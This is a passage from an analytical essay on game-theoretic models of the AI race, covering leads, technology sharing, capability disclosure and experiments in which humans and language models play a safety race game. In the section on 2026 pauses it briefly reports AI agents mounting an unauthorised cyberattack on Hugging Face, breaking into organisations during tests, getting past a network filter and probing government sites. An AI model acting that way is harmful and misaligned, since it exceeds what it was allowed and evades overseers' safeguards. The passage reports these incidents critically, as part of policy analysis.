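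*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) finds a similar pattern under a stricter assumption. In its main model, only the current leader can win, so a laggard has to overtake first. Each side can make steady progress or try a risky move that may put it further ahead or further behind. The laggard quits if the gap is large enough and otherwise takes the risky move, however poor the average return. When the laggard is close to quitting, the leader may gamble too, to try to push it out. A laggard may therefore gamble even if it can't win directly from behind, as long as it can still overtake.

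Liu's model also suggests a danger in sharing just enough to bring a rival back into the race, since both sides may then gamble. The laggard gambles over a wider range of gaps as the prize grows relative to the cost of competing. If governments see advanced AI as an enormous prize, a laggard might keep gambling when it is so far behind that an ordinary company would quit. However, the model doesn't include a shared disaster, so a risky move can only damage the progress of the side that makes it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 experiment with human players, participants who were behind also leaned towards unsafe choices.

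A third way to model the finish is to have the laggard's chances fall gradually. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the laggard's chance of winning depends on the size of the gap relative to technological uncertainty. If uncertainty is 0.15, a laggard that is 0.3 behind has a 12% chance of winning when both sides pause and a 27% chance when it alone races. If it is 0.6 behind, racing raises its chance only from 2% to 5%. The gain from racing shrinks as the gap widens, so a laggard that also fears disaster should eventually stop racing.

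Which of these finishes most resembles the AI race depends partly on what counts as winning. If the first developer to complete a particular system wins, a lab six months behind can't win just by skipping its final tests, unless the leader's tests take more than six months. Otherwise, it would have to save time earlier in development or hope for a breakthrough. But Stafford and colleagues also count a successful cyberattack on a rival's banks as a possible win, and a state might manage that with the second-best system if the target's defences were poor. Even then, a weaker system may not be good enough. In AISI's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks against whole networks than on short hacking tasks, and the long attacks are probably closer to what such a gamble would require.

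## Does a leader spend its lead on safety?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader trades its lead for safety (s = Δ/e), but a real leader might prefer to get further ahead. In three papers from 2026, the leader can choose between waiting and pressing on, and their results differ on whether a larger lead makes it wait.

### A leader that can pause and start again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with at that date, rises at a steady speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as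 the leader gets further above it.

Two distances describe the race: how far the leader is above the threshold, and how far the follower is behind the leader. If both firms run at full speed, the leader's distance above the threshold grows and the gap between the firms stays the same. If the leader pauses, both distances shrink. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so equal progress by both firms raises both their profits.

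The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms run at full speed forever. In the pacing pattern, the follower runs at full speed until it draws level, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once level, the firms wait for the threshold if it is not too far behind them, then advance along it together.

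Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous an endless race would be:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and level firms can't keep pacing forever;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing isn't.

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper boundary is the growth a single firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because pacing then slows the firms very little.

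In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but the leader will wait only if it believes that its rival will also slow down after drawing level. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. If the rival never slows, a leader that waits for it and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. If the rival will pace after drawing level, waiting is worth about 0.370 by the paper's formulas.

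### What a smaller gap does to the pause

A smaller gap shortens the time that the leader waits alone, but not necessarily how long the frontier is paused. Suppose the leader pauses while the rival keeps working at full speed, and the safety threshold, rising at half of full speed, will take four weeks to reach the leader's level. If the rival is ten weeks of full-speed work behind, the threshold reaches that level first, and the leader then advances at half speed for another 12 weeks before the rival catches up. If the rival is only two weeks behind, it catches up after two weeks and both firms wait two more. The frontier is paused for four weeks in both cases.

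The gap has a larger effect on whether the leader pauses at all, and this effect is the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found. The proof of the main theorem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that widening the gap never makes a racing leader pause. While the leader waits, its rival's progress reduces its profits, and the safe period when both firms pace begins only once the rival catches up. A rival that is further behind takes longer to catch up, so the leader loses more profit and waits longer for the safe period.

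The table applies the paper's formulas to a leader at the threshold. The growth rates are the same, the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, and the rival will pace once it is level with the leader. Values are multiples of the leader's current profit.

| Lead | Value of slowing until the rival draws level | Value of racing on | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Slows |
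| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Slows |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Races |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.345 | Races |

The switch comes at a lead of about 0.29. If the hazard is above the upper boundary of 1, a leader on the threshold slows down regardless of its lead, so the size of the lead matters only for technologies of intermediate danger.

The model has no option to share, but one is easy to add. A leader that is 0.4 ahead races forever, which eventually ends in disaster. If it gave its rival enough knowledge to halve the gap, the leader would slow down and the race would become safe. But the stronger rival would immediately cut the leader's profits by 18%, and even with the safer future included, the leader would end up about 16% worse off than if it had kept racing. An outsider, such as a government worried about the public, might therefore want the leader to share, but a profit-seeking leader in this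 model would not choose to.

It also depends heavily on whether the rival will keep racing after catching up. If so, the leader in the middle region races whatever the gap, and sharing achieves nothing.

### Does a distant rival make stopping easier?

The same two economists had reached a nearly opposite result about large leads two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). There they assume that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from pushing the frontier further. A firm stops when the proportional gain in profit from more progress no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. They also assume that a stronger rival never reduces this proportional gain and may increase it. This assumption holds in a contest for market share, because a firm that already has nearly all the customers can't win many more.

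A firm whose rival is stuck at the starting line therefore stops no later than one whose rival has kept level, and usually earlier. With one set of inputs from the paper, the firm with the stuck rival stops after about 1.9 units of time, when the accumulated chance of disaster is 44%. Level rivals continue to about 3.5 in the equilibrium that the paper constructs, and by then the chance is 78%. (The percentages follow from the paper's hazard formula, and the inputs are illustrative.)

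The papers differ mainly in what the distant rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival is stuck, so the leader can stop and keep its position. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rival keeps advancing at full speed, so a leader that stops loses its whole lead. Chinese AI developers are much more like the second rival. A lead might therefore make a leader careful if the leader can stop without losing it, but might not otherwise.

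In both models, risk depends only on the most advanced system, so the follower's system adds none. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in their conclusion that a second firm near the frontier might add almost as much risk as the leader. Sharing would then increase the danger directly by creating a second dangerous system, even if it also made the leader more willing to pause. They also conjecture that a firm that stops would lower the risk for those still racing, which might encourage them to continue. They prove neither point, but the first seems hard to dismiss for AI, because two independently trained systems can fail in different ways.

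### When the laggard races and the leader doesn't

Roussel and colleagues study a race between two states instead of firms, and the race has an end point. Each state either pauses, which makes its system safe, or races, which gives its system a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The race happens only once, so neither state can respond to what the other did.

With technological uncertainty σ, the front-runner's odds of winning are e^(Δ/σ) to 1 if both states do the same thing. If it pauses while the laggard races, the effect is the same as losing 0.15 of its lead, and the odds become e^((Δ − 0.15)/σ) to 1. Setting σ to 0.1 gives these chances:

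| Gap | Front-runner wins if both race | Front-runner wins if it pauses and the laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% |

At the larger gap a lone pause is cheap, and at the smaller one it makes the laggard the favourite.

Whether the states race or pause then depends on how bad they think a disaster would be, compared with the value of winning safely. The paper names four outcomes. In "Preemption" both race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Subversion" the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to, so either a joint pause or a joint race can last. The next table shows when each outcome occurs in a winner-take-all race.

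| Cost of a disaster (a safe win = 1) | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.8 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 2.8 to 3.9 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.9 to 4.3 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 4.3 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

At a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses in every row of the table. At a gap of 0.1, it pauses regardless of what the laggard does only if a disaster would be more than about 4.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. This is the best formal support for the view that leaders can't slow down while the gap is small.

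It also makes sharing look dangerous. Suppose both states rate the harm from a disaster at 2. With a gap of 0.3, only the laggard races. It has an 18% chance of winning, and a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, so the overall risk is 2.7%. If sharing reduces the gap to 0.1, both states race and the risk rises to 15%. Sharing could help if they rate the harm between 2.8 and 3.9, because a joint pause becomes possible and would remove the 2.7% risk, but both states might equally end up racing.

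Letting the loser keep something helps, as in Bova and colleagues' windfall model. If losing still brings 30% of the value of a safe win, both states pause at a gap of 0.1 once the cost is above about 2.7, instead of 4.3.

Roussel and colleagues disagree with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because the two models reward the leader differently. In Roussel's model, the leader wants to win once, and a large lead lets it be careful and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader earns money from its lead every day and loses some of that money each day it waits. A state that wants to reach a decisive technology first is probably closer to Roussel's leader, and a company with quarterly revenue is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's. In an AI race led by companies under one government's protection, both motives are present.

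### What the Manhattan Project did with its lead

The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The United States now knew that its rival was effectively out of the race.

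The project didn't slow down. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that it never worked harder to speed up than in the period between the German surrender and the use of the bomb. The army tested the first device on 16 July 1945, the day before the Allied leaders' conference at Potsdam opened, and didn't warn people living downwind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, but almost nobody followed him. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. He also recalled that, months before he left, he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

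This is a strong example of a leader using its lead to get further ahead, though it isn't a clean test. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the bomb was useful against an enemy that had none. The physicists had also calculated that an explosion almost certainly wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, so they saw little risk of a shared disaster that would justify slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, they thought they were in the low-risk region, where a leader races whatever its rival does. Still, the case counts against the view that a leader relaxes when its rival falls away, because the United States found new reasons to hurry, including a new rival.

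One AI company, OpenAI, has behaved more as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it was well ahead, and spent much of the time before the model's release in March 2023 testing it and training it to refuse harmful requests. But that work also made GPT-4 a better product, and in the meantime OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off much of the present race.

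### Company policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic has explicitly linked pausing to having a lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that promise in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

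By Roussel and colleagues' numbers, this rule is reasonable for a single company, since pausing alone when the gap is small mostly lets someone less careful win the race. But if every company adopts the rule and several labs are within a few months of each other, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In that case they would be in the "Trust" outcome, and the rule would select the worse of its two equilibria. A leader that gave away its lead would also release itself from its duty to pause.

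OpenAI's rule depends on what rivals release and doesn't mention a lead. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Even with these conditions, a leader following this rule could lower its safety requirements because a rival behind it was careless. Sharing could make this happen sooner, because a rival that received the leader's methods could release a dangerous system earlier than it would have alone.

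### The call to slow down, and the pauses of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that Anthropic, which he runs, and its competitors must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two main reasons. AI was getting better at building more advanced AI, which could take progress beyond human control, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He wanted companies to use the extra time for alignment, testing, and research into how models work internally.

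Neither reason is about having a lead, though the lead may have made the proposal easier to accept. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the essay, argues that the West could slow down without losing its dominance because China is too far behind. Anthropic's offer to act alone was also quite limited, and did not include letting a rival catch up. According to Outlook India, the company committed to letting independent evaluators work inside it, while limits on progress would come from coordination among developers in democratic countries, with government involvement where necessary.

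Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. If every company slows by the same amount, their order doesn't change, which benefits the leader. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, saw the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. Since both a sincere leader and a self-interested one could ask for a general slowdown, the request alone is weak evidence of motive. Whether the leader was willing to keep waiting as its rivals caught up would be better evidence.

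The companies also can't decide alone what happens to the American lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed Amodei, but Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Musk also qualified his support: according to Outlook India, he thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse by customers, but a lab that did only that would still get further ahead in private.

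By then, some companies had already paused parts of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how, after the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company halted some of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks in August. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

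OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting all other training of its most capable models and any evaluation or use of them that involved tools. Two news agencies reported that it did so in response to an incident. The Press Trust of India cited an agent that had gotten past a network filter during training, and the Associated Press cited agents that had probed US government sites.

The timing suggests that incidents prompted these pauses and that a lead at most made them possible. American developers had been months ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, so if a lead were enough to make a company stop, these pauses should have come earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) also treats a fault as the reason to stop, writing that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong".

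The pauses are also evidence against the claim that a leader can't slow down while its lead is small. OpenAI and Anthropic were each other's closest rivals and nearly level, and both stopped some of their training within weeks of each other. But two weeks is less than a tenth of even a six-month lead over China, and Anthropic wasn't going at full speed throughout OpenAI's pause. The September pause was a harder test, because OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

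## What if sharing reveals how close the rivals are?

When rivals share technology, each also learns how advanced the other is. Suppose an American lab offers a Chinese lab a training method, and the Chinese engineers reply that they have used a better one since the spring. Neither side has gained any technology, but both now know that the gap is smaller than the Americans thought. That knowledge can matter as much as the technology, because competitors act on how large they believe the gap is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can set its safety at Δ/e only because it knows Δ, the size of its lead.

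Public benchmarks already show roughly how released AI models compare. Outsiders can do little more than guess about the models that labs keep for internal use, but a sharing deal could reveal more about them.

### Why ignorance is safest in a one-shot race

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the risk for three cases: no team knows anyone's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.8. As before, µ is the highest capability a team can have.

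| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, µ = 2 | Risk of disaster, µ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 62.5% |
| Only its own (private information) | 27% | 78% |
| Everyone's (public information) | 35% | 75% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest because they can't tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. With µ at 2, giving up 0.1 of safety raises such a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth at most 0.8 to the team, so the extra chance is worth at most 0.04. But the team already had a 50% chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut makes a disaster 10 percentage points more likely. The expected loss is 0.05, which is more than the gain, so the team takes every precaution.

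A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety of c/1.8 at this level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When µ is 2, the winner's safety is below 0.5 in about 20% of races. When both teams know the gap, the winner's safety is below 0.5 whenever the gap is less than 0.4, which happens in 36% of races. Two strong teams would each be careful if they knew only their own capability, but they cut corners when they know the gap is small.

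When µ is 0.6, public information is slightly safer than private information. Every team is now weak, and even the strongest possible team would choose a safety level of only 0.33 if it knew nothing about its rival. It would choose a higher level if it could see that it was well ahead. Private information becomes the safer case when µ rises above about 1.54.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that outsiders might encourage teams to share information about their capabilities when enmity and µ are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

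The advantage of complete ignorance has little practical use. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know far more about their own models. The realistic choice is between private and public information, and the risk differs between them by only eight percentage points in one column of the table and three in the other. By comparison, halving the lead in the earlier example raised the risk by 25 points.

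### Races in which luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with even a tiny advantage always wins, which makes knowing that the race is close unusually dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model through a quantity called decisiveness, m, which measures how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If one state's score (capability minus safety) is higher by d, its odds of winning are exp(md) to 1. A lead of 0.1 then wins 50% of the time if m is 0, 62% if m is 5 and 99% if m is 50. Decisiveness is the inverse of the technological uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' model, so an uncertainty of 0.1 there corresponds to an m of 10.

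Luck makes level rivals much more careful. If a state reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Since winning instead of losing is worth se, the gain is mεse/4. The expected cost is ε/2, because each state wins half the time. The two are equal when

s = 2/(me).

With an enmity of 0.8, evenly matched rivals choose a safety of 0.25 if m is 10 and 0.5 if m is 5, and they take every precaution if m is 2.5 or less. The next table gives the overall risk of disaster at the same enmity once both sides know the gap, calculated from the model's payoffs.

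| Decisiveness | Rivals level | Leader 0.4 ahead | Leader 0.8 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% | 12% |
| Infinite (no luck) | 100% | 50% | 0% |

When luck plays no part, the race is most dangerous when the rivals learn that they are level. At a decisiveness of 5, learning this still makes the race more dangerous, but by less. At 2.5 it does no harm, and the small remaining risk occurs when one rival is behind. That rival then cuts a few corners on safety, because it usually loses and would suffer from its carelessness only if it won.

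Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart, but makes them cut safety sharply to win if they are close. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public information is usually safer than private information. States that know only their own capability can't tell when one of them has effectively no chance of winning, so they keep taking some risk even when luck matters a great deal.

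An early draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives an idea of what counts as high. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it found public information riskier only when m was above about 6. That threshold shouldn't be treated as general. At those settings, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at about 49% in both cases, so the two are almost equally risky even in a race without luck.

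Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery and colleagues suggest that it would be high if developers could reach transformative AI by applying more computing power to known methods, and lower if they had to search widely for new ideas. Forecasts that derive the American lead from computing power assume something close to the first case. If that assumption is right, the United States and China would do better not to find out that they are nearly level. But if developers still need several unpredictable breakthroughs, openness about capabilities is probably safer.

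A leader that overestimates its rival may cut corners to stay ahead of a threat that doesn't exist, and sharing could also correct that mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute some of the Manhattan Project's haste to American uncertainty about German progress. They quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But learning that a rival is behind can have little effect in practice, since the project didn't slow down once the Americans learned that Germany was far behind.

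The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety accounts for a quarter of the total, two states with an enmity of 0.8 and no information choose a level of safety about a fifth lower than if only the winner's counted, provided they weren't already taking every precaution. They do so because each state's own carelessness now adds less to the risk if it wins. Risk also rises with the loser's influence in the other information cases, so sharing that gives the laggard's system more influence over whether a disaster happens could add to the danger, whatever it reveals.

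### Hidden progress and mutual restraint

Secrecy looks much worse when competitors can respond to each other over time. In the main model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm immediately sees how advanced its rival is. In an extension, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its models after a fixed delay, and profits and risk depend only on deployed models.

Suppose two firms are level, both advancing along the safety threshold at half speed, and one secretly switches to full speed. With a six-month delay, the other firm doesn't notice until the cheat is three months of full-speed work ahead. It can then race too, but it can't go faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap. A longer delay makes cheating more rewarding because the permanent lead is larger.

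How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous racing is. The table uses the growth rates from the earlier examples, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which both firms will keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
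| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At intermediate levels of danger, firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could report this progress, the kind of arrangement Anthropic accepted in September 2026. If racing is only mildly dangerous, inspection can't make the firms hold back, since each would rather race even if its rival could immediately see it racing.

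Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* studies a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm notices only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, when one firm stops, its rival won't respond in time, and both may race until disaster strikes. A short enough delay rules this out, although each firm would still like the other to stop first.

Faster news can also do harm when firms distrust each other. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and might ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, two rational firms can still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If the news arrives sooner, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Only when the delay drops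 below about 0.56 is a firm better off stopping first and counting on a rational rival to follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave two suspicious rivals worse off.

### Why the models disagree about information

In a one-shot race, a competitor can use what it learns about its rival only to decide how many corners to cut. It can't promise to be careful for as long as its rival is, because there is no later round in which to respond. In a repeated race, a competitor can slow down and speed up again if its rival cheats, but only if it can see what its rival is doing. Emery and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their one-shot model, noting that information plays a different role where agreements are possible.

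The models also concern different kinds of information. In the one-shot models, the danger comes from knowing a rival's capability level, while in the repeated models, restraint depends on knowing its conduct, such as whether it has paused. The two are hard to separate in practice, since the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* detect cheating by watching each other's capabilities. An evaluator might partly separate them by reporting only whether a developer had stayed within an agreed limit. But if the leader had promised to wait until its rival caught up, the evaluator would also have to report when that happened. Both rivals would then know they were equally advanced, which would be dangerous if the agreement failed.

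### What a sharing scheme should disclose

If the rivals have no agreement to slow down, Armstrong and colleagues' results favour keeping capabilities private whenever enmity is high and skill matters more than corner-cutting. In that case, the leader should not share its newest model, because the laggard could test it and work out how far behind it is. An older model would reveal only that the leader is at least that advanced. The leader also shouldn't demand the laggard's test scores in return for technology, even if they would be useful.

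Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support more openness, at least when luck plays a large part or the gap is wide. A leader might be tempted to publish its lead only when it is large, but the laggard would soon learn that silence meant a small lead. A fixed rule, under which both sides always report or never do, avoids this problem, though always reporting would sometimes reveal that the lead is small. Neither version of the model covers the choice to adopt such a rule, because both take what each side knows as given.

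Where the rivals do have an agreement, Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that each side should disclose what it is building before deploying it, including the start of large training runs and any pause. They would not need to disclose how they train their AI systems, since restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models depends on seeing a rival's progress, not on being able to copy it. That distinction matters between states because, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), even cooperation on safety can expose sensitive information about strategic technology and advance a rival's capabilities.

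An agreement may also collapse, and both sides will still know what they learned from it. A report that a rival paused in March will be of little use by the following winter, but a training method may remain useful for years.

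## How do competitors who are behind behave in practice?

In theory, a competitor who is behind may quit, keep pace or gamble. The evidence on what such competitors actually do comes from laboratory games, sport and a few well-known accidents. None of it comes from a rivalry in which the leader shared technology, so it is relevant to only one part of the argument for sharing, the claim that being behind makes a competitor reckless.

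### A race game with human players

The closest thing to a direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move took the company forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

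A player also earned 1.4 units more from an Unsafe move than from a Safe one, whatever the rival did. But Unsafe moves raised the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned and could happen only to players who won or tied. This risk equalled the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

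Under these rules, even a tiny lead greatly increases a player's expected earnings. In a nine-round race in the 60% group, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, she finishes half a step ahead with a setback risk of under 7%, and can expect about 103 units, while the other gets 8.6. If both always play Unsafe, they also tie but can expect only 27 units each. So a player who is one Unsafe move behind has a strong reason to play Unsafe too, even though both would do better if neither had done so.

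Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players in the group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other traits.

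### How much did being behind matter?

The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 players to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move depended on the player's last move, the rival's last move and the gap between the two players.

When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe 58% of the time, that would lower the chance to 51%. The result is barely significant at the usual 5% level, and only when the analysis adjusts for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not significant.

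The sign of the estimate also depends on what the player just did. The table adds up the published coefficients to show how each extra step of lead changes the odds of an Unsafe move.

| Last round | Adjusting for first move | Not adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% | −21% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% | −4% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% | +23% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% | +28% |

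Players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again after an Unsafe move of their own. This was the more common situation, since more than half of all moves were Unsafe. A simpler analysis, which estimates a single effect of the gap across all situations, shows no sign that leaders were more careful. The paper's abstract states without qualification that being ahead reduces Unsafe play, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

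The rival's last move mattered more. If a player had just chosen Safe and the rival had chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would switch to Unsafe were about 84% higher than if both had chosen Safe. Falling two steps behind had roughly the same effect, but that takes four rounds in which only the rival plays Unsafe. However, the effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play.

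Either result is also hard to read as cause and effect, because players got ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals. Players inclined to take risks would therefore tend both to be in the lead and to choose Unsafe next time. This biases the estimates towards making leaders look reckless, and may hide some of the caution that a lead produces. A cleaner test would give a random half of the players a head start.

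For the question of sharing, the most important feature of the game is that Unsafe players endangered only their own winnings. Players who lost the race faced no penalty for past recklessness, so someone hopelessly behind could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the extra 1.4 units without risk. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a laggard risks a disaster that would also hurt itself. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would accept that kind of danger to avoid defeat. It provides slightly better evidence that competitors copy each other's conduct. If real developers do the same, a leader that is visibly careful may do more to make its rival careful than one that hands over technology and keeps racing.

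### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They also re-ran the original analysis on the human data and got almost identical coefficients, which rules out an arithmetic error but not the problems of interpretation.

Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average. The models also reacted to risk quite differently. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano chose it about as often at every risk level.

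Pham and colleagues compared how leading models, including those tied for first, and last-place models played in races with three to five players. Some of the models had instructions to act as a cautious or a risk-seeking executive.

| Model and instruction | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no instruction | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
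| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no instruction | 84% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind if it had no instruction or a cautious one, but fewer if it had a risk-seeking one. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because frequent Unsafe play puts a model in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. Being ahead or behind made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano. The instructions had much larger effects than position. Switching from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

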